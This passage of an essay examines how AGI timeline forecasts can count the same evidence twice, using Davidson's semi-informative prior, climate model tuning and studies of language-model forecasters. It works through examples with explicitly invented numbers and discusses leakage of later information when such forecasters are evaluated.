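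Another reply is that scientists in 1915 did learn something, namely that general relativity explains Mercury's orbit. Garber developed this idea, which drops the assumption that people see all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Glymour thinks it is right in a sense, but doubts that the relevant relation is simple logical implication. The reply explains why an argument like Patel's about progress in mathematics can justify an update for a forecaster who already knew the results. That update happens only once, when the forecaster first sees the connection.

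### Isolated since 1956

Davidson imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only about the inputs to AI research and the absence of AGI. The forecaster's prior is a counterfactual prior of this kind, and Davidson's choice of 1956 answers Glymour's question about how far back to go. The forecaster may not know of comparisons between AI systems and the brain, estimates of how far researchers have progressed toward AGI, or even the judgment that AGI won't arrive by 2023 because current systems are too weak.

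Following those rules is difficult for people who already know the answers. A commenter on *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, an online discussion of Glymour's problem, gives the example of predicting what would have happened if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. Even someone who has never read a book about Napoleon has heard of people "meeting their Waterloo". The commenter suggests training language models only on texts from before a given date, which would make them the first forecasters who don't know the outcome. Another commenter doubts that anyone could keep all later information out of the training texts.

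The choice of 1956 itself depends on hindsight. Davidson picks it because people now generally regard that summer's Dartmouth conference as the beginning of AI research, which nobody could have known then. He also considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 1650, around the time philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. A start date of 2000 depends most on hindsight. Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then, but knowing that requires a modern estimate of how much computation the brain does. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, however, the three later dates give similar chances of AGI by 2036: 4.1% counting from 1945, 4.2% from 1956 and 4.8% from 2000. Counting from 1650 lowers the chance to 2.3%.

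Davidson's description of AI as a serious scientific field matters more, because it is his main reason for not choosing a tiny first-trial probability. In a footnote, he raises the objection that AI in 1956 was a new branch of computer science that might have been a passing fad, and he concedes that his description may draw on later information.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much that information could change a forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 thought AI had a 30% chance of becoming a serious field and a 70% chance of being a fad, and assigned AGI a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the first case and 1/3000 in the second. After 64 years without AGI, and with no other news, they would put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 1.5%. Learning that AI had become a serious field would raise it to 4.2%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.9.

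Using that information is not in itself a mistake. Davidson's isolated person hears each year how many AI researchers there are, and would have realised long before 2020 that AI was not a fad. But the 4.2% then already takes into account that the field survived and grew into a serious discipline. A reader who uses the same ratio to raise the 4.2% again because AI has become a major field gets 11%.

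Hindsight also affects the reference classes. One of the four consists of technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, so someone whose knowledge stopped in 1956 couldn't have chosen it. Davidson supposes that ten such technologies could transform society and that fewer than one will succeed in two decades. A reader estimating how many will succeed may draw on how well those fields, including AI, are doing. Davidson also chose his list of 11 past achievements knowing how the history of technology turned out.

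He also says that he sometimes adjusts his inputs when they lead to forecasts he finds unreasonable. Some of these checks are harmless. For example, he thinks AGI shouldn't be ten times as likely in the 2050s as in the 2060s, and people can agree with that without knowing anything about modern AI. But a person in 2020 may find a forecast for 2036 too low because of what AI systems can already do.

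Davidson doesn't say how much these judgements moved his numbers, so the size of any overlap is unknown. He says people could reasonably differ from his reference-class figures by a factor of three in either direction. If hindsight changed the first-trial probability by that much, the forecast could be anywhere from 1.6% to 8.9%, a far wider range than the choice between 1945 and 2000 produces. The reference classes are therefore the first place to look for hidden evidence in Davidson's prior.

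### Tuning a climate model and testing it

Climate scientists have a similar problem, since they can't forget the temperature record when they build a model. They also use that record to set the model's uncertain quantities, a step they call tuning or calibration. Many then refuse to treat the good fit as evidence for the model. Steele and Werndl quote Randall and Wood as saying that agreement with an observation can't build confidence in a model tuned to match it, and others warn of circular reasoning.

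Steele and Werndl defend using the same data to tune a model and to confirm it, and they add that holding some data back for a separate test can waste information. They treat a model as a family of versions, one for each setting of its unknown quantities. Tuning means comparing versions within a family, while confirmation can mean comparing one family with another.

A small example shows how this differs from real double counting. Suppose a quantity starts at zero and grows either along a straight line, y = at, or along an accelerating curve, y = at², where a is 1, 2, 3 or 4. All eight possibilities are equally likely at first. A measurement is correct 60% of the time, too high by 2 20% of the time, and too low by 2 20% of the time. At t = 2, the measurement is 6.

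| Version | Predicted value | Chance of measuring 6 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, a = 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Line, a = 2 | 4 | 20% | 14% |
| Line, a = 3 | 6 | 60% | 43% |
| Line, a = 4 | 8 | 20% | 14% |
| Curve, a = 1 | 4 | 20% | 14% |
| Curve, a = 2 | 8 | 20% | 14% |
| Curve, a = 3 | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| Curve, a = 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |

Each row uses the measurement once, by multiplying the initial probability by the chance of measuring 6 and rescaling. This tunes the line by making a = 3 its most likely setting. It also makes the line more probable than the curve, since the line's rows add up to 71% and the curve's to 29%. Comparing the models only requires adding up their rows, so it needs no second update.

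The average chance of measuring 6 is 25% for the line and 10% for the curve, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Someone who starts from 71%, which already includes this ratio, and multiplies the odds by 2.5 again because the line fits better gets 86%, mistakenly using the same likelihood ratio twice.

The example works because the eight versions and their probabilities were fixed before the measurement. A scientist who wrote the list afterwards might keep all four curves but include only the line with a = 3, because it fits. The comparison would then be 60% against 10%, and the line would again reach 86%, even though the scientist seemed to have used the measurement only once. This risk is a good practical reason to want new data. A measurement at t = 3 can't have influenced the list, and the line with a = 3 has to predict 9.

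Steele and Werndl accept the danger, and cite a warning by Frame and colleagues that scientists may tune a model with evidence that has already shaped their priors. They think the remedy is to avoid using the evidence twice, rather than to insist on separate data. They are right in principle, but their remedy is hard to apply when nobody remembers which facts influenced the list of models.

Other philosophers give new data a larger role. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, describes several conditions under which a successful prediction supports a model more strongly than a fit arranged by its builders. Worrall judges evidence by whether scientists adjusted the theory to fit it, not by whether they already knew it. By that standard, Mercury's orbit could count in full for general relativity if Einstein had not used it to build the theory. Worrall adds that adjusting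 a theory to known facts is not always bad science. For example, Adams and Le Verrier devised a theory to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

Statistical methods also differ on whether the same data can be used to tune and confirm a model. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, show that classical hypothesis testing allows this, whereas cross-validation supports part of the case for using separate data. In cross-validation, a scientist repeatedly fits a model to some of the data and tests it on the rest.

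Separate past data would not settle every doubt about a forecast. Stainforth and colleagues argue that the future climate will be in a state nobody has experienced, so past temperatures can neither tune nor confirm a model of it. Steele and Werndl point out that if this is correct, splitting the past record in two doesn't help. They also note that the true explanation may be missing from the list of models. The measurement of 6 favours the line over the curve, but it can't show that either is right unless someone can estimate how likely a 6 would be under the possibilities nobody has thought of. Both problems arise when someone extends a trend in AI capabilities to systems far beyond any that exist.

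### Doing without a separate prior

If nobody can reconstruct a prior free of hindsight, a forecaster might instead judge all the evidence together. Davidson accepts that this is sometimes more practical. He gives the example of predicting when the next iPhone will be released, which doesn't require a base rate once Apple has announced the date. He says the same of cases where one can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. He concedes that, for some people, this kind of evidence about AI is the most important, and his prior excludes all of it.

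Statisticians have also questioned whether a prior can be separated from the evidence. In *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) observe that a prior is supposed to be independent of how the data are measured, yet the usual ways of choosing one implicitly assume a particular kind of measurement. Similarly, Davidson's 1/300 can't be interpreted without knowing what counts as a trial, and that choice also determines how much each year of failure changes the estimate.

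Daniel Kokotajlo criticises the separation for a different reason. Forecasters often divide their reasoning into an "outside view" based on similar cases and an "inside view" based on the details. Kokotajlo argues that "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but that people now use it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange. The evidence that reference classes work well doesn't apply to all of these. He lists Cotra's model under both headings, because people have described it both ways. He wants people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they mean. He doesn't want forecasters to give up reference classes, and mentions Davidson's as a genuine use of them.

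The labels "outside view" and "inside view" can also conceal double counting. Suppose someone takes an outside view from a survey of experts and then adds an inside view based on compute growth. The labels suggest separate evidence, but the experts already knew about compute growth. The overlap would be much easier to notice if the person said, "I started from the survey and then adjusted for compute."

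One objection to Kokotajlo's proposal was that most people still pay too little attention to similar past cases, and that without the label they might rely on even worse arguments from the details. The risk is real, but it concerns how people choose their evidence, and they can still use a reference class when they name their method.

An advantage of judging all the evidence together is that the forecaster doesn't have to imagine being ignorant or decide which facts came first. In the earlier example of the two newspapers, whichever report someone read first had a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other had a ratio of 1.5, so the pair always had a ratio of 6. *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* proposes dividing the credit by averaging over every possible order, which would give each newspaper a ratio of about 2.45. A forecaster who only wants the final probability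 can skip that step and use the combined ratio of 6.

But finding the 6 still requires knowing how the papers depend on each other. Most of Enke and Zimmermann's subjects gave the shared source too much weight, even though they had no separate prior to confuse with their evidence. A forecaster who forms one overall judgement can make the same mistake, and nothing in that judgement will reveal it.

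An overall judgement is also hard for other people to update. Suppose two forecasters each give AGI a 20% chance by some date, one mainly because of METR's time horizons and the other mainly because of expert surveys. If METR then found a serious error in its measurements, the first should change their forecast a lot and the second much less. A reader who has only the two 20% figures can't tell how much each relies on METR's measurements, and so can't tell how much to change it.

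## Ways to keep the prior and the update separate

Forecasters can make their numbers easier to update by publishing a list of what went into them. Davidson's appendix does this, and it is a good model because it also lists the evidence he left out.

### Listing the evidence

| Davidson takes into account | Davidson leaves out |
|---|---|
| A serious scientific field has aimed to build AGI since 1956 | What AI systems have achieved and how they work |
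| Science has produced many important technologies, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially since about 1950 | Estimates of how much of the way to AGI researchers have come |
| Most relevant experts consider AGI feasible in principle | When AI researchers expect AGI |
| AGI is an ambitious goal that would have a massive impact | Comparisons between the designs of AI systems and the brain |
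| Past and projected years of effort, AI researchers and compute | Estimates of how much computation AGI would take |
| Some intuitions about which forecasts would be unreasonable | Physical limits and theorems from computer science |

The list sorts claims rather than sources, so the 2017 survey of AI experts belongs in both columns. A reader with new evidence can check which column it belongs in. Davidson's prior doesn't reflect a mathematical proof by an AI system, so the proof belongs in the right column. The number of AI researchers belongs in the left column, at least for the versions of his forecast that use it.

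But a list of excluded evidence shows what its author meant to leave out, and the model may not match it. Davidson's list excludes estimates of how much computation AGI would take, yet some of the compute rules behind his overall 8% are built on such estimates. A reader who trusted the list could therefore count part of a comparison with the brain twice. The entry about intuitions is also too vague to check.

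*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of list into a procedure for AI systems that search the web and forecast events. The system computes a base probability from a quantitative model, such as a model of share prices, and records the inputs. It then looks for other relevant factors, drops any that the base probability already reflects, and revises, merges or drops those that share a cause. It multiplies the odds by a ratio for each remaining factor.

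On questions from the prediction market Polymarket that closed in April and May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a mean squared error of 0.1225 with this procedure and 0.1342 as an ordinary search agent. The market's prices had an error of 0.1494. The checks for overlap may explain only part of the improvement, because the procedure also changes how the system finds data and sets its base probability.

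### Fixing a cut-off date

A cut-off date is simpler than a list. Evidence people had by that date belongs to the prior, and anything they learned later belongs to the update. This works well if the forecaster published a number at the time, as Davidson did.

The method is much weaker when someone tries to reconstruct an earlier state of knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some settled before any model's training data ended and the rest after every model's training data ended. They told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. A model that used only that information should have done equally well on both sets, since human forecasters had found them about equally hard.

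The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. It removed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics questions. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, one model answered 100% and listed the parliaments that had ratified.

Most of the leakage was harder to see. Models trained to reason at length left later events out of 98.8% of their explanations but kept a larger advantage than the other models. Li and colleagues tested only language models, but a person's explanation of a 1956 prior may be no more reliable.

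A more reliable way to keep later knowledge out is to train a language model only on older texts. A commenter on Glymour's problem suggested this, and researchers have now built several such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained one on English texts from before 1931 and describe it in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Even so, an earlier version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current version can still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later knowledge can get in through texts with wrong dates, or through introductions and footnotes added to old texts.

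Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further to keep later knowledge out of their model. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from its training texts. To teach it to answer questions, they used only example answers whose words, apart from common function words, came from a passage written before 1914. They then measured how improbable the model rated 2,344 historical events. It rated events after 1913 as less probable than earlier ones, while a modern model showed little difference.

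These models are still too weak to be much help in forecasting AGI. The 1913 model answered 43% of the questions correctly on an easy science test, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. A model with a 1956 cut-off would come closest to Davidson's isolated forecaster, but it would have to be far more capable to produce a useful probability.

A series of models with successive training cut-offs could be even more useful. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar family. If such models became good forecasters, one could ask each the same question. The difference between the 2019 and 2020 models' answers would then estimate how much the news of 2020 should change a forecast that already includes everything before it. Other differences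 in the models' training would have to be small enough not to obscure this effect.

### Changing the inputs and rerunning the model

When a model already has an input for some piece of evidence, the safest way to use new data is to change that input and run the model again. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year forecast for 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. To allow for growth of 11% a year in AI research, a forecaster can count each year as about 2.5 typical years, as before. The 70 failures become 174 and the ten remaining trials become 25:

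25/(299 + 174 + 25) = 5.0%

Rerunning also keeps forecasters from using an outdated likelihood ratio. In 2020, switching from calendar years to compute trials with the aggressive spending forecast raised the probability from 4.2% to 12.3%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. Applying that ratio to the 2.6% would give 7.9%. Rerunning the compute version with actual growth gives 5.5%, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio is lower because more than half of the expected trials have already failed.

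The method doesn't work for evidence that has no input. Davidson's model has nowhere to enter a mathematical proof by an AI system, so a forecaster might be tempted to raise the first-trial probability instead. Getting from 2.6% to 10% this way takes a first-trial probability of 1/21:

10/(20 + 70 + 10) = 10%

But that choice also implies that in 1956 there was a 70/90, or 78%, chance of AGI by the end of 2026. The forecaster meant only to account for recent progress in AI, but has also assumed that AGI looked easy from the start. Evidence of recent progress needs its own likelihood ratio.

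### Asking what each fact adds

A forecaster can also try to estimate each conditional likelihood ratio directly. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this with a language model. An AI agent searched the web for evidence on 80 forecasting questions. For each batch of results, the model rated how typical those results would be if the answer was yes, and separately if it was no, on a scale from 0 to 10. Murphy turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio.

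Some versions gave the model only the new results, and others also gave it what the agent had already found. Because the ratios tended to overcount the evidence, Murphy weakened them all by raising them to a power below 1. With a power of 0.35, for example, a ratio of 4 becomes 1.6.

| Method | Score (100 is perfect, 50 is chance) | Best power |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability only | 63.1 | – |
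| Ratios that ignore earlier results | 63.1 | 0.05 |
| Ratios given summaries of earlier evidence | 65.7 | 0.35 |
| The agent's own overall judgement | 70.4 | – |

Ratios that ignored earlier results were almost useless, since the power of 0.05 applied to them shrinks a ratio of 4 to 1.07. Taking earlier evidence into account helped only when the model saw a summary of it. Adding only the full text of the earlier results gave no improvement over the starting probability. Murphy chose each power using the same 80 questions, so the scores probably overstate the ratios' accuracy a little, and the agent's overall judgement still beat them. A forecaster who is bad at estimating ratios may do better with an overall judgement, even though other people will find that judgement harder to update.

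Fear of double counting can also make people discard too much. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested the common instruction to count each source only once. In their task, two sources each issued three reports on a yes-or-no question, and every report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors of reports from one source were correlated. When all three reports from a source agree, their correct combined likelihood ratio is:

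| Correlation between reports | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.9 |

Counting the source once always gives 1.9, which is correct only when the reports are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count it once in all 744 cases with independent errors, and their answers were typically about 20 percentage points from the correct probability. They had done much better without the instruction. It made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies. Cao and colleagues' procedure sometimes drops every factor with a shared cause, which risks the same loss of accuracy.

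### Five pieces of evidence in December 2026

A forecast for the end of 2026 uses these methods together. The forecaster starts from the calendar-year figure of 2.6% for AGI by 2036 and wants to update it on five pieces of evidence. First, the forecaster marks which of them the prior already reflects and where they overlap.

| Evidence | In the calendar-year prior? | In a compute-based prior? | Main overlaps |
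|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute has grown more than 3,000-fold since GPT-3 | No, apart from growth typical of other fields | Yes | Proofs and benchmarks, which it helped make possible |
| The number of AI researchers has grown quickly | No, apart from about 4.3% a year | Mostly not | Compute, because investors pay for both |
| AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems | No | No | Benchmarks, especially in mathematics |
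| AI systems have saturated many benchmarks | No | No | Proofs and compute |
| An expert newly predicts AGI by 2036 | No | No | The other four, which the expert knows about |

The forecaster now needs likelihood ratios. All the numbers below are invented to show the size of the error, not to estimate when AGI will arrive.

Suppose the five facts are all signs of an AI boom, a period in which money, researchers and results grow unusually fast. Suppose also that, given no AGI by the end of 2026, the probability of a boom is 80% if AGI arrives by 2036 and 10% if it doesn't. Finally, suppose the facts are independent of each other once we know whether there is a boom.

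| Evidence | Chance in a boom | Chance without a boom | Likelihood ratio by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 90% | 30% | 2.17 |
| Researchers | 80% | 30% | 2.00 |
| Proofs | 50% | 5% | 4.32 |
| Benchmarks | 80% | 20% | 2.62 |
| Expert forecast | 60% | 10% | 3.33 |

For compute, the chance of rapid growth is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% if AGI arrives by 2036 and 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36% if it doesn't. The ratio is 78/36, or 2.17, which is close to the effect of rerunning Davidson's model with compute trials. The same method gives the other ratios.

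A forecaster who treats the five facts as independent multiplies all five ratios and gets about 163. The prior odds are 10/369, so:

163 × 10/369 = 4.4, or a probability of 82%

The correct answer comes from comparing 100,000 histories in which AGI arrives by 2036 with 100,000 in which it doesn't. Compute grows rapidly in 78,000 of the first group and 36,000 of the second. Of those histories, 59,400 in the first group and 15,300 in the second also have rapid growth in the number of researchers. Given the growth in compute, researcher growth has a ratio of (59,400/78,000)/(15,300/36,000), or 1.79, instead of 2. Continuing through the list leaves 13,826 histories in the first group and 1,736 in the second. The combined ratio is 7.96, which gives a probability of 17.8%.

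The next table shows each step, first in the order of the list and then in reverse.

| Step | Evidence added | Conditional ratio | Probability | Evidence added in reverse | Conditional ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute | 2.17 | 5.5% | Expert forecast | 3.33 | 8.3% |
| 2 | Researchers | 1.79 | 9.5% | Benchmarks | 1.76 | 13.7% |
| 3 | Proofs | 1.86 | 16.4% | Proofs | 1.31 | 17.3% |
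| 4 | Benchmarks | 1.08 | 17.4% | Researchers | 1.02 | 17.6% |
| 5 | Expert forecast | 1.02 | 17.8% | Compute | 1.01 | 17.8% |

Both orders end at 17.8% because checking the facts in a different order doesn't change which histories contain all five. It does change how much each fact moves the odds. The expert's forecast more than triples the odds when it comes first and barely raises them when it comes last.

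Forecasters can check their conditional ratios by applying the evidence in different orders. If two orders give different answers, at least one of the ratios is wrong. But this check won't reveal the most basic mistake, which is multiplying the five separate ratios, because that gives 82% in every order.

In this example, more signs of a boom would barely raise the forecast above 17.8%. Someone certain that there was a boom would use a ratio of 80/10, or 8, which also gives 17.8%. A forecaster who thinks that mathematical proofs reveal something about AGI beyond the existence of a boom should give them a higher conditional ratio, and would end above 17.8%.

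Counting all five as one piece of evidence would undercount them. A forecaster who kept only the strongest, the proofs, would get 10%.

A forecaster who starts with the compute-based 5.5% has already used the first fact, compute growth. The other four facts, taken in the order of the first list, multiply the odds by about 3.7 and give 17.7%, almost the same answer as before. Also multiplying by 2.17 for compute growth would count it twice and give 32%.

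### Removing one fact

A forecaster can find out where a forecast uses a fact by removing the fact and recalculating every number that depends on it. In the December example, removing the proofs should also raise two other ratios, because the benchmarks and the expert's forecast now provide evidence of a boom that the proofs had already supplied. The ratio for the benchmarks rises from 1.08 to 1.62 and the ratio for the expert from 1.02 to 1.22, so the forecast falls only from 17.8% to 17.2%. If the forecaster deleted only the ratio for the proofs, the forecast would fall to 10.4%.

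For the forecaster at 82%, removing the proofs divides the odds by their full ratio of 4.32 and lowers the probability to 51%. This is a warning sign, because if removing each fact divides the odds by that fact's full separate ratio, the forecaster has treated the facts as independent.

Removing facts one at a time can make important evidence look unimportant. The proofs seem to matter little because the benchmarks and the expert support the same conclusion, but removing all three lowers the forecast from 17.8% to 9.5%. It therefore helps to remove related facts together as well as separately. Cao and colleagues similarly removed every factor that their system had added to its base probabilities. The forecasts got worse in every comparison, so the factors were informative as a group, though some could still have overlapped.

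The test also depends on knowing how the fact affected each part of the estimate. Removing METR's faster measurements from the model behind AI 2027 would require changing the starting doubling time, but no calculation shows how far the weights on an accelerating curve should fall. Davidson's 1/300 has the same problem.

### Testing the procedure on past data

Double counting tends to make forecasts too extreme, which can be detected by comparing forecasts with outcomes over enough past cases. In the earlier example of two newspapers with some shared sources, a forecaster who treats them as independent gives certain bridges a 64% chance of opening on schedule, when only 40% of those bridges do. The mistake would be obvious after a few hundred bridges.

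AGI will arrive at most once, so any test of a method for forecasting it has to use other technologies. Davidson suggests listing what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking whether his method would have given well-calibrated forecasts. He also suggests using predictions from 1850 to 1920 to estimate the first-trial probability. The test would have to use different predictions from the estimate, because a method will look better calibrated than it is when tested on the cases used to set its inputs.

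Anyone who compiled such a list today would also find it easier to remember the predictions that came true. This is a form of leakage, in which information from after the forecast date gets into the test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several other forms:

- **The choice of questions can give away the answer.** Suppose a test contains only questions that have already been settled, and one of them asks whether something will happen by 2036. In 2026 the answer must be yes, because a no would still be undecided. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now.
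- **Search engines can reveal later events.** A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College, a connection that became important only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Web pages also change without getting a new date.
- **A model may know about events after its stated cut-off.** GPT-4o has an official cut-off of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, although it could have guessed from earlier reports.
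- **A model may copy human forecasts.** If a model has seen the market's probability, its agreement with the market is not independent support. Murphy's agent receives the market price on purpose, so someone who averaged its forecast with the market's would count the market twice.

Researchers can reduce leakage of later information but have trouble eliminating it. Murphy filtered searches by date, had a model screen the results, limited the data tools to earlier dates and blocked websites that would reveal the answers. A second model still found later information in about 1.5% of the results that passed the screening. If leaks were independent, a forecaster who read 30 results would have a 36% chance of seeing at least one.

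*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes testing for memory directly. The researcher gives the model a company's name and a date, without any news, and asks what it recalls. If it recalls which way the share price moved, its success on that case is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

Leakage can hide double counting. Double counting makes forecasts too extreme, but if the forecaster has already seen the answers, those extreme forecasts will look accurate.

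Testing on events that haven't happened yet, as Cao and colleagues did, avoids this, but many questions can still depend on the same event, a problem that Paleka and colleagues raise. Someone who assumed in September 2024 that one candidate was certain to win the US presidential election could have done very well on hundreds of questions about 2025 without being a good forecaster, or very badly if that candidate lost.

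AI progress could have the same effect. Forecasters who counted the AI boom twice would have expected very fast progress. If progress then turned out to be very fast, they would have beaten more careful forecasters on many questions about benchmarks, revenue and research, though those questions would amount to little more than one test. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, but there has been only one AI boom on this scale.
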